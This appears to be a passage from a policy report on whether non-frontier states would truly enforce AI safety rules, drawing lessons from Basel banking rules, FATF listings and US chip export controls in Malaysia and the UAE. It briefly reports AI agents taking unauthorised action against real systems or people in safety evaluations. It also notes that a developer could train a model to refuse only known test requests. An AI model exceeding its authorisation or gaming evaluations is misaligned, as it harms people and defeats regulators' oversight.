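Enforcement hurts different people in different countries, so it helps to group non-frontier states by their stake in AI. Malaysia hosts large data centres, South Korea backs national AI developers, and the United Arab Emirates does both. Most other states only use foreign models. Their regulators vary in strength. Australia's are capable, but the lawyers in Okoro and colleagues' study saw Nigeria's as weak.

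Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, group developing countries differently, by how capable they are and what they want from AI governance. They put the UAE with India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, as states that seek autonomy in technology and regulation, and use Southeast Asia's regional bloc as an example of states that balance rules from abroad. They explain what governments do mainly by capability. The banking evidence suggests that capability is not enough, because Nigeria's fairly well-rated supervisors still held back when enforcement would have exposed weak banks. Interests also differ within the Southeast Asian bloc, since Malaysia has a huge data centre industry to protect and Laos does not.

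The predictions assume that frontier powers keep promoting their standards and that no AI catastrophe changes the politics:

| Duty | Hosts large data centres | Backs a national developer | Only uses foreign models, capable regulators | Only uses foreign models, weak regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document | Compliance | Compliance, with flattering content | Compliance | Compliance by large foreign developers, little by local firms |
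| Report incidents | No binding rule | Mock compliance | Compliance by local firms, gaps among foreign developers | Mock compliance |
| Test models and fix the problems | No binding rule | Mock compliance | Selective adoption, limited to local uses | No binding rule |
| Secure data centres and check customers | Mock compliance on customers | Compliance | No binding rule | No binding rule |

Two of the cells may look odd. A state with a national developer should find it fairly easy to secure its data centres, because the developer wants to protect its own models and is often the main customer. This would be harder for a state whose data centres depend on foreign tenants for revenue. A state with weak regulators is more likely to adopt an incident rule than a testing rule, because a reporting form is easy to create after a scandal. But without staff to investigate, the regulator won't receive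 any reports, even if no minister is protecting anyone.

Many states will never face the question about data centres. Cai and Guan estimate that all of Africa has about 260, less than 6% of the American total.

### A rule that firms would probably follow

Suppose Australia required every developer that sells a general-purpose model there to publish a safety framework describing which risks it tests for and what it does about them. The largest American developers already publish such a framework for California, and those that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code have to write one for Europe. To comply in Australia, these developers would add a few pages to their existing framework and put it online.

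Developers could easily give Australia less documentation than they give Europe. But supplying the same documents also takes little effort, so a developer gains almost nothing by refusing once a government with valuable contracts asks for them.

Checking is just as easy. A journalist could list the ten best-selling models and look for the documents in an afternoon. If one were missing, the regulator could publicly name the developer, since it would have no local jobs to protect. I'd estimate perhaps a 90% chance that most of the largest developers would have published their documents a year after such a law took effect.

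The estimate is lower for small developers, and for foreign ones that release open-weight models without an office or paying customers in Australia. It also covers only whether the framework exists. A developer could publish an excellent framework and then ignore it, just as Thailand published its economic data on time without anyone being able to check the figures. To find out whether developers follow their frameworks, Australia would need the more expensive testing duty.

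### A rule that would probably stay on paper

Suppose a government ministry has invested $500 million in a national AI developer and is also responsible for AI safety. The country has copied the EU rule that developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Three weeks before the developer is due to release its new model, the national safety institute finds that the model can help an amateur break into hospital networks. Retraining the model would take four months and make it worse at ordinary programming. If the developer spends $20 million a month, the delay would cost $80 million, not counting any lost customers.

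The minister can order the delay, but that puts the investment at risk. Parliament can weaken the law, but foreign customers would notice. The easiest choice is to accept a promise that the next version will fix the fault. The developer can then truthfully announce that it has completed national safety testing. A hospital abroad that buys the model would see the same announcement whether or not anyone had fixed the fault.

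The safety institute probably could not prevent this, because most such institutes have no power to act on what they find. The minister would also be in much the same position as Vietnam's central bank, which supervised the state-owned banks while representing the state as their owner.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. Serious testing is therefore likely to find problems that someone has to pay to fix.

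This prediction may be wrong, however. If the developer publishes the model's weights, researchers abroad can repeat the test, which makes faking compliance risky. A government may also fear an attack on its hospitals more than a bank's hidden losses, because the harm could come within days. Foreign customers may also insist on their own tests. A fair estimate is a 60% chance that a government in this position would allow the release without the fix.

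### What the United States requires of countries that import its chips

The conditions that the US government attaches to exports of advanced AI chips are the closest current test of these predictions. The government designed them to keep computing power from China, not to prevent AI accidents, so they are an imperfect proxy for a safety standard. But they require much the same from a host state as the duty to secure data centres, since in both cases someone has to guard the chips and find out who uses them.

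Quartz (2026) reported that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one that operates outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, reminded exporters of this on 31 May 2026. The bureau was not enforcing its country-based licence rules for sales of these chips to other buyers. A Chinese company could also try to rent the chips over the internet instead.

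A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has covered rented computing power since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, because otherwise they could avoid the licence requirement by not asking.

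"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers also needs a licence.

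The rule is stricter for five countries where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up in China: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the customer is, unless an American company or its subsidiary will use the chips and the exporter reports the sale. The bureau will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, tighten their access to chips or blacklist the people and firms involved.

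### Malaysia

Since July 2025, after pressure from Washington, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. But it requires no licence to import chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

Without those records, the permit rule relies on smugglers to apply for permits, so it is very hard to enforce. If 1,000 chips arrive and a smuggler sends 300 of them abroad labelled as office equipment, customs has no list that would show they are missing. Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to collect information about customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services.

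The rule was tested in November 2026, when the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed faced renewed allegations that it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. Two days later he said he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Megaspeed said it took American export law extremely seriously and welcomed scrutiny.

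The Malaysian government then acted quickly. On 13 November the trade ministry said that it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that Megaspeed had done so. After Washington released its new rule, the government planned to tell 117 approved data centre projects to comply once it had the official requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A day later a deputy minister announced a review of past shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

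On 1 December, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari had asked the US for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules without proper records of the chips' customers.

Malaysia may be unable to enforce its permit rule, or unwilling to. It lacks the information, and the United States has not always shared what it has. Singapore's authorities said they "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. But Malaysia could have required importers to register when it introduced the permits, and it had a strong reason not to investigate closely. Data centres accounted for 43.9% of all approved investment in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4%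 in 2021. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

Serving Chinese customers did not necessarily break any rule at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". The reports also do not establish that chips left Malaysia illegally. So far the case shows that the state could not have enforced the rule well, but it does not prove a cover-up.

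Private firms reacted faster than the Malaysian state. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for new data centres, and one said that no lender will finance a company once the United States starts to investigate it. Investors took RM5.5 billion, or an eighth, off the value of YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and warns that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk.

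### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has moved in the opposite direction, from strict conditions to easy access. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The allegations against G42 were older and less specific. In early 2024 the chair of a congressional committee asked the department to investigate the company's links to Chinese companies, and G42 denied ties to the Chinese government.

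In July 2026 the United States dropped the export licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) gives mainly political and commercial reasons. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor* also lists the country's status as a major defence partner.

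The department also promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the decision and its security risks.

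The UAE may well have guarded its chips carefully. G42 had a lot to lose, and a state that uses most of the computing power itself has fewer unknown customers to check. But a reward given largely for being an ally is weak evidence that the country complied. The reward also changes the incentives, because an Emirati official may now think the alliance protects the country's access to chips even if some go missing.

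### How well do the chip cases fit the prediction?

Malaysia fits the prediction fairly well. Under foreign pressure, it adopted a rule that would be expensive to enforce and hard to check, and sixteen months later the government was still trying to find out whether anyone had broken it. The UAE is consistent with the prediction that states with a national developer will secure their data centres, but too little information is public to confirm it.

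Other parts of the story fit less well. Anyone who read Malaysia's rules could see that it had no import licences or customer records, which looks partly like selective adoption. If the permit rule was meant to satisfy Washington, it failed, because the bureau put Malaysia on its list anyway. The bureau also listed Singapore, which had opened its own investigation in 2025. A government that expects the same treatment whether or not it enforces a rule has little reason to enforce it or to pretend convincingly that it does.

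Host states also have some reason to wait. The previous American plan for worldwide chip licensing, issued in January 2025, was never enforced, and the bureau has now formally withdrawn it. A government that had rushed to build an inspection system around that plan would have wasted its money.

Malaysia will probably pass a law to monitor data centres, since the minister has said he is considering one. His plan would require applicants to disclose who operates a data centre, where it is and how many chips it will bring in. Malaysia will probably then act against small traders who smuggle chips, because they have few powerful friends. It is much less likely to act against a tenant that fills a large share of a data centre, unless the US government names the tenant first. Firms may also split their Chinese business among unlinked data centres that each stay below the threshold. This would be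 legal if the data centres were really unlinked, which an inspector would find hard to verify.

### The case that most states will refuse openly

A rival prediction is that mock compliance will be rare, because most states will openly refuse AI safety rules or adopt only the parts they like. Ethiopia did this with Basel II and III, and could do so because its banks did not depend on foreign partners. Most states are in a similar position on AI safety, because few outsiders insist that they adopt the rules.

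The evidence so far favours this view. Most of the provisions in Schwab and colleagues' survey are not binding, and a government that has published only guidelines is not pretending to enforce a law. South Korea announced its grace period openly.

The two predictions overlap more than they conflict. The table predicts no binding rule or openly selective adoption in six of its sixteen cells and mock compliance in four. The predictions differ on states for which refusing would be too damaging. Malaysia clearly meets two of Dafe and Engebretsen's three conditions for lasting mock compliance. Refusing openly would be economically damaging because its data centres need American chips, and real compliance would be politically damaging because many of their customers are Chinese. Malaysia may also meet the third condition, state control of a profitable market, through the land, power and permits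 that data centres need.

If countries with frontier AI developers attach more conditions to chips, models or market access, more states will be in Malaysia's position and mock compliance should spread. Otherwise, the rival prediction will probably be right almost everywhere.

### What would prove the prediction wrong

The number of AI laws that countries pass will not settle the matter, because both real and mock compliance begin with a law. Better evidence should be available by the end of 2029:

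- **Data centre customers.** The prediction is wrong about host states if several of them cut off large, paying tenants after their own investigations, without the United States naming the tenants first. An early sign will come after 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period ends for data centres that already serve Chinese companies to obtain an American licence.
- **National developers.** It is wrong about testing if at least two governments publicly delay or withdraw a model from a developer they support because their own institute found a danger. Fines on foreign developers would not count, since they cost the government little.
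- **Incident reports.** Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. If official registers in states with weak regulators regularly contain serious cases that journalists had not already found, firms there are reporting honestly. A nearly empty register in a country with many press reports would support the prediction.
- **Safety documents.** If a capable regulator makes publication compulsory and several of the largest developers still refuse or leave the market, even the cheapest duty costs more than the prediction assumes.
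- **Open refusal.** The rival prediction wins if most states that depend on American chips publicly decline to check data centre customers and accept the loss of supply, or negotiate written exemptions instead of adopting rules they don't apply.

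## Which ways of writing a rule make paper compliance harder?

Compliance with a rule is harder to fake when an inspector can check it against facts instead of relying on the firm's judgement. Some evidence from banking supports simple rules and rules about results. The case for a graded standard, with a small core for every state, rests mostly on regulators' opinions, and the case for giving importing states a say in drafting rests almost entirely on argument. Applying any of these four approaches to AI is an inference.

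### Simple sums and banks' own models

Under Basel II, a large bank might need 200 million calculations, which Haldane (2011) attributes in *Capital Discipline* to the increase in risk categories from around seven under Basel I to over 200,000. He argues that regulators can hardly supervise a bank if they cannot verify the ratio it reports.

Banks seem to have used this freedom. *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (Haldane, 2013) shows that the average risk weight at 17 large international banks fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% in 2011. Their borrowing grew steadily in the years before the financial crisis, so their assets are unlikely to have become half as risky.

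Most regulators outside the Basel Committee avoided the problem by not allowing such models. Jones and Zeitz found that 19 allowed them in 2015, no more than in 2010. In the survey by the World Bank and Basel Committee, regulators were most likely to adopt a standard in full if it was simple and came with a ready-made standardised version. Both findings concern adoption, so they show which rules regulators thought they could handle but not whether they enforced them.

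Banks can still comply only on paper when a rule uses simple arithmetic. Thai banks could hide their losses under Basel I because measuring a bank's capital requires judging which borrowers will repay.

Simple inputs also make paper compliance harder. Rojas-Suarez and Beck (2019) suggest in *Six Recommendations for Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets* that developing countries may need cruder tools than Basel III offers, such as limits on lending to one industry or in foreign currency. An inspector can read a loan's currency in the contract without guessing whether the borrower will repay. Such a limit restricts one common source of hidden losses, though it doesn't reveal them.

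### The leverage ratio as a backstop

The leverage ratio removes risk weights from the sum. The bank in the earlier example has assets of 1,900, own funds of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000. Suppose its regulator lets it use its own models, and these halve its risk-weighted assets to 500. The 8% minimum now requires own funds of only 40, so the bank could sell 60 of its government bonds and pay the money to shareholders:

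capital ratio = 40 ÷ 500 = 8%

leverage ratio = 40 ÷ 1,840 = 2.2%

The payout would satisfy the capital rule but break the 3% leverage minimum. Under both rules, the bank could pay out only about 44. The leverage ratio therefore limits the damage from a model that understates risk, even if nobody at the regulator understands the model.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, tested whether risk-weighted capital ratios or leverage ratios better predicted which banks got into trouble in the financial crisis. Of about 100 banks with assets above $100 billion, 37 failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly, but the leverage ratios of the 37 troubled banks were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a highly significant difference.

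Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio predicted the 442 failures, and the leverage ratio had no significant relation to them. Banks in importing states probably have more in common with a small American bank than with a global one. The best reason for a leverage ratio in those states is therefore that a regulator can check it with little effort, not that it predicts failure better.

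The Oxford researchers Jones, Beck and Knaack (2018) recommend the leverage ratio on similar grounds in *Room to Manoeuvre*, calling it easier to implement than Basel III's more complex parts. They also say it is more popular than the liquidity rules, but the 2015 survey showed the opposite.

### Are simple rules easier to game?

Critics usually object that firms quickly learn to get around a simple rule. If the bank in the example swaps its 500 in government bonds for company loans, it takes on much more risk, but its leverage ratio stays at 5.3%. The older risk-weighted ratio does reflect the added risk, falling from 10% to 6.7%. Haldane and Madouros accept the objection and want the two ratios to have equal standing. They also think 3% is far too low, since the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

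Haldane replies that complex rules are easier to game because they contain more loopholes. As evidence he cites research on tax avoidance and a 1988 study of around 100 American banking groups. After the United States introduced a leverage ratio in 1981, the groups took more risk on average, but those the rule constrained behaved no differently from the rest.

Banks can also game simple rules. Under Basel I, they offered 364-day credit lines, which needed no capital. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the leverage ratio may have predicted failures of small American banks poorly because banks subject to it had moved into riskier assets. Pairing a simple rule with a second one that fails in a different way seems wiser than relying on either alone.

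### Thresholds for training compute

The closest AI counterpart to the leverage ratio is a threshold for the computing that went into a model. The sum is simple. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is about the level at which the EU presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm. Like the leverage ratio, the figure does not measure danger directly, and developers can game it much as banks did with 364-day credit. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or use better algorithms to get the same abilities from less computing.

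The banking evidence suggests adding a second trigger. A law could cover any model that passes the computing threshold or has more than a million users in the country. A developer that trained a powerful model using less computing than the threshold would then escape the law only if few people in the country used it.

A host regulator also can't count chips in a foreign data centre. Its rule could instead cover every model that the developer has notified to the European Commission, and require a copy of the notice. To escape the rule, the developer would have to contradict its own filing in Brussels. But the host state would inherit Europe's definition, including any later change that weakens it.

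### A small core and a higher tier

Proportionality means matching a rule to the bank's size and risk and to the regulator's own capacity. In the World Bank and Basel Committee's survey, more than 80% of the 90 jurisdictions did this for at least part of their financial system, and about half of those had separate tiers for different groups of banks.

The Basel Committee's *Application of proportionality* (2026) gives voluntary advice on simplifying the rules. It recommends that a simpler rule be stricter, to make up for measuring risk less precisely. For example, a regulator might drop the detailed categories for company loans but raise the minimum ratio. Under this advice, all versions should still meet the Core Principles, and the simpler rules should be a "stepping stone" towards the full standard.

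The Philippines has both a stricter tier and a looser one. *BSP okays small banks' capital adequacy standards* (Chipongian, 2020) reports that the central bank approved separate minimums in 2020 for independent rural, cooperative and thrift banks. These banks must hold common equity of 6% and Tier 1 capital of 7.5%, and meet an existing total capital ratio of 10%, all above the Basel III minimums.

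The central bank has also changed the risk weights on loans to small businesses. GEG & BSG present this as a case of regulators writing rules that fit their country better than the Basel text. The history is less clear-cut:

| Date | Risk weight on qualifying small-business loans | Own funds needed for loans of 1,000, at a 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2002 | 100% | 100 |
| From November 2002 | 75% | 75 |
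| From April 2020, temporarily | 50% | 50 |

The 2002 cut followed the draft of Basel II, as BCR Publishing reported at the time, so the Philippines was adopting a Basel rule early. The 2020 cut departed from Basel by loosening the rule, contrary to the committee's advice on simpler standards. It was a pandemic relief measure, and Manila Bulletin's *BSP extends MSME relief measures* (2022) reports that it was extended to June 2023.

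Still, the central bank changed the weight openly, so an analyst could recalculate a bank's ratio with the old one. That would have been impossible if the regulator had quietly ignored breaches to protect small firms. But the lower weight applied only to loans with payments up to date, according to the Daily Guardian's *BSP adopts relief measures in support of the MSME Sector*. This gave banks one more reason to report late borrowers as paying on time.

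There is little evidence that proportionate rules work. About 45% of the jurisdictions that use them told the World Bank and Basel Committee that the rules had materially helped stability, and none said they had done harm. But fewer than a quarter had assessed whether the rules were effective, and no low-income country had.

### Does a lower tier look second-rate?

Governments adopted Basel II and III partly to impress outsiders, and adopting a lower tier of rules may not do that. Basel II included a simplified method for credit risk, meant for developing countries. The committee never updated it for Basel III, as GEG & BSG point out, so a regulator who chose it would look out of date. They add that regulators who adapt the rules may have to explain to politicians why the country falls short of "global best practice". If a lower tier doesn't impress outsiders, it could fail to prevent paper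 compliance, because the governments most tempted to comply only on paper would still claim to meet the higher tier.

Indonesia's experience suggests that the stigma can be avoided. Its banks did very little securitisation, so it wrote a simplified rule for it. Jones and colleagues report that the Basel Committee's reviewers found the rule appropriate for such a young market, and Indonesia still received an overall grade of "largely compliant". But Indonesia is a member of the committee, and a small country outside it receives no such grade to show investors.

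Rojas-Suarez and Beck therefore want the World Bank, the IMF and the Basel Committee to promote the Core Principles, instead of Basel III, as the main sign of good regulation. This would give poorer countries a respectable target they could reach, but they could still pretend to reach it, as Nigeria's fairly good score on the principles shows.

The stigma should be weaker in AI, at least for now, because few investors seem to check whether a country has AI safety rules. A state that openly enforces a short list of rules therefore has less to lose than a central bank that stays on Basel I.

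### A core list for deployers

A core AI standard for weak regulators should bind organisations that they can visit. A law copied from Europe might tell developers to "assess and reduce large-scale risks". To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show that an assessment was inadequate, which few people anywhere can do. Four narrower duties for hospitals that use AI for diagnosis would be much easier to enforce:

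| Duty | How an inspector could check it | What a hospital could still fake |
|---|---|---|
| Register the model, its version and its use | Open the system and compare it with the register | Tools that staff use on their own phones |
| Test it on 200 past patients before using it | Rerun 20 of the cases | The choice of easy patients |
| Name a doctor who can overrule it and switch it off | Ask the doctor to do both | Whether the doctor ever disagrees with it |
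| Report serious harm within 72 hours | Compare reports with patients' complaints | Harm that no patient notices |

Suppose the hospital reports that its system found 95 of 100 known cancers among past patients. The inspector picks 20 of the 100 and reruns the system on them, and it finds 12. At the reported rate it should have found about 19, so the inspector can see that something is wrong without knowing how the system works.

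These duties would not prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon. A state that adopts only this core leaves that danger to the developer's home regulator and should say so in the law. States with better-staffed regulators could add a second tier, in which they test models themselves. A state should add this tier only once it has the staff, because a duty to test that nobody can carry out would again lead to compliance only on paper.

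### Results instead of documents

A document can describe a careful process that never took place, so a rule may work better if it specifies the required result. Banking regulators tried a version of this by giving several banks the same hypothetical portfolio and asking how much capital their models required. A bank whose figure was far below the others' could not explain it away with a persuasive description of its model.

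Haldane reports that in the British exercise of 2011, the highest risk weight for each type of loan was more than three times the lowest. In an international exercise on trading portfolios, one bank's model required $1 of capital where another's required over $1,000. The exercises revealed the problem but did not solve it, as the range in Britain had not narrowed since 2007. Haldane wanted regulators to publish the results, but he conceded that banks might respond by copying the most lenient model.

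Share prices offer another check that does not rely on a bank's own reporting. Haldane compared 33 large banks before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. The banks that later needed government help had reported capital ratios that were, if anything, slightly higher than the others'. But over the two years before the collapse, the market value of their shares relative to their assets was about five percentage points lower than the others'. This method is of little use in a country where few banks have actively traded shares.

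Governments may also pretend less when outsiders can easily see the outcome, as Walter's comparison of data and accounting standards hinted.

For AI, a host regulator could check whether the model on sale is the one that the developer tested at home. This matters because a developer can submit an excellent safety report on one version and sell another. With an open-weight model, the check is almost mechanical:

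1. The developer gives the regulator the safety report and a fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that a standard program computes from the file.
2. An inspector runs the same program on the copy that a local hospital uses.
3. If the codes match, the files are identical. If anyone has changed even one of the model's parameters, the codes will differ, and the hospital has to explain the change and test the system again.

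A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, so the inspector can't fingerprint it. The regulator could instead send the same 200 dangerous requests to the local product and to the one sold in Europe. If the European product refuses 190 and the local one 150, the gap is too large to be chance. The regulator can then ask the developer to explain the gap without first knowing its cause.

Neither check shows that the model is safe. Both depend on the home regulator having accepted a good test, and a model that refuses a request in English may still answer it in Swahili. A developer that knew the 200 requests could train the model to refuse them, so the regulator would have to keep them secret and replace them often. Several small states could share that work.

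A more basic objection is that judging developers by results can come too late. A law could punish a developer after its model has helped cause an epidemic, but safety testing is meant to prevent one. For such dangers, governments still need rules about testing and security before release, even though firms can fake documents more easily than results.

### A say for the states that import the rule

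The Oxford researchers want the countries that import the Basel rules to help write them. GEG & BSG propose that the committee build simpler options into each standard from the start and study the effects on developing countries before adopting it. The committee's consultative group would make its own proposals, and a small independent body would audit the committee's work. In *The Future of Global Financial Regulation*, Jones and Knaack also propose adding economic development that includes the poor to standard-setters' existing goal of financial stability.

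Countries might comply better with rules they helped write. Basel II's standard method relies on credit ratings, but Jones and Knaack note that most African countries have no local rating agency. A Tanzanian supervisor involved in drafting the rule could have pointed out that it would change little in Tanzania. A government that helped shape a rule may also find it harder to dismiss the rule as foreign when its own banks complain.

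So far, importing countries have made little use even of channels open to everyone, such as public consultations. In consultations on the Basel rules, officials and firms from developing countries never made up more than 20% of respondents, according to research that Jones and Knaack cite.

There is almost no direct evidence that helping to write the rules makes a country more likely to comply with them. Japan helped write Basel I and still let its banks count doubtful tax savings as capital, while Pakistan had no seat on the committee and came to apply the rules fairly seriously. Researchers could test this better by comparing enforcement in countries that joined the committee in 2009, such as Indonesia and Turkey, before and after they joined, with enforcement in similar countries that stayed outside.

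More participants could also make a rule worse. A ministry that owns a stake in a national AI developer might use its seat to write in exemptions, and long negotiations could leave the rule out of date, since models change within months.

Before finalising a duty for deployers, the drafters could test it by asking regulators in Kenya and Peru to apply it to one local hospital each, with the staff they already have. If an inspector can't tell after a week whether the hospital complies, the drafters should rewrite the duty or move it to the higher tier. The trial would reveal duties that a regulator can't enforce, but not those that a minister would later tell the regulator to ignore.

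## Which ways of checking and rewarding compliance work?

Governments respond most when outsiders publish how well a country's rules work in practice and a bad result loses the country business. The international regimes for money laundering and aviation safety meet both conditions. In bank supervision, a bad assessment has few consequences. No international body yet assesses how states enforce AI safety rules. Even for money laundering and aviation, the evidence that governments react is stronger than the evidence that crime has fallen or flying has become safer.

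### Assessments by lenders

Since 1999, the IMF and the World Bank have sent teams to examine countries' financial systems. Many of these teams grade bank supervision against the Basel Core Principles. They talk to supervisors and bankers and look at what inspectors actually do, so they can find problems that the Basel Committee's reviews of written rules miss. They are also willing to give poor grades, as they did to Angola in 2011.

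However, most countries can turn down an assessment or postpone it for years. The IMF requires regular reviews only for the most important financial centres, and even those reviews don't have to grade every principle. A government can also refuse to have the detailed grades published. Governments that expect poor grades have the most reason to refuse, so the published assessments probably make supervision look better than it is.

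The assessors' employers also lend to many of the countries they assess. If the IMF announced that a borrowing country's bank supervisors were overlooking bad loans, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, and the country might need a second loan or fail to repay the first. The staff will also want the government to cooperate next time. They can avoid trouble by leaving a grade unpublished instead of softening it.

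A poor grade carries no penalty in itself. The lenders can make reform a condition of the next loan, but that may produce only a law on paper, as it did in Tanzania.

### Separate ratings for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, gives each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, assessors compare the country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations and grade it on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, as FinIntegrity explains. For effectiveness, they grade the country's results on 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low, according to *FATF Mutual Evaluations*, a guide from the software vendor MemberCheck. The outcomes range from understanding the risks to cooperating with other countries.

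Suppose a law makes banks report suspicious payments, and they file 40,000 reports a year, but the police never open a case. The country could be rated fully compliant on reporting and still get a low rating for how it uses the reports. The Basel Committee's peer reviews have no separate rating for how rules are used in practice, which would reveal a similar failure in bank supervision.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank paper, describes how the task force rates countries. A team of about five experts usually spends ten working days in the country. At least 27 weeks later, the members meet to settle the report. The country can dispute its ratings before that meeting, so the ratings are partly negotiated, but the members make the final decision. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists both sets of ratings for every country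 assessed.

In 2022, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Effectiveness was only 21%, according to the trade site CoinGeek, and there seems to be no newer overall figure. NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of the task force's 2024–25 annual report, puts technical compliance above 75% in all major areas. But Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reports that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing.

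The gap of 55 percentage points does not measure mock compliance, because results take longer to achieve than laws and a country may have too few investigators. The two scales may also differ in how hard it is to pass. Still, counting only laws would give a far too favourable impression. Nobody has a comparable pair of figures for the Basel rules.

The task force began a new round of assessments in late 2025, with more emphasis on effectiveness. Countries with weaknesses now get a list of the most important actions to complete within three years, according to FATF (2025).

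### What a listing costs a country

Three times a year, the task force publishes two lists. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them, and the black list names those that have failed to do enough. Grey-listing does not in itself prohibit any transaction.

Foreign banks do most of the enforcing. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks build official country lists into their compliance software and typically update them only when the task force publishes its decision. Banks then run more checks on payments from a newly listed country, and some lower their limits or end the relationship.

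Researchers disagree about how much this costs. An IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), produced one of the highest estimates. Lagarda and Verastegui and the law firm White & Case summarise others:

| Data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Offshore banking in 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Payment messages between banks, 2004–2014 | Listed countries receive 7–10% fewer payments |
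| Bank inflows, 2010–2015 | Cross-border liabilities fall by about 16% |
| Capital flows, in the IMF paper | Inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP |
| Bank and capital flows in 86 countries, in Lagarda and Verastegui | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The newest estimate is probably the most reliable, because it deals best with an obvious difficulty. Countries get onto the list because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions put off investors anyway. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore use two methods:

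1. They use machine learning to predict both a country's inflows and its chance of being listed from a large set of economic conditions, such as American interest rates and commodity prices. They then check whether inflows fell short of the prediction in the quarters around a listing.
2. They compare inflows just before and just after the task force publishes its decision. Most of a country's weaknesses don't change from one quarter to the next, so a sudden drop points to the listing itself. This method gives a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

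For a country with a GDP of $80 billion a year, or $20 billion a quarter, the first method implies that quarterly inflows are $260–520 million lower around the listing. After the country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40–70% of the loss, perhaps because banks that have closed an account are slow to reopen it.

The estimates leave out part of the cost. Some banks react during the assessment, months before the listing, and some money moves to informal channels or cryptocurrency that the data do not include. Because the figures are quarterly, other bad news in the same quarter could also explain part of a drop.

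### Does listing change what governments do?

Governments work to get off the grey list. In 2024–25, five countries left it, 11 notably improved their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, and 15 had better supervision and more compliance by private firms, according to NGM. A country can't leave just by passing laws. In June 2026, for example, FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its plan but still required a visit to verify that the reforms had begun and would last.

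Nigeria left the Financial Action Task Force's grey list in October 2025, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and South Africa, even though its bank regulator had held back on enforcing Basel II. The task force had given Nigeria specific tasks, checked its progress and could end the penalty, whereas nobody had done this for Basel II. The comparison isn't exact, because enforcing Basel II threatened to close several banks at once and stricter checks on payments don't.

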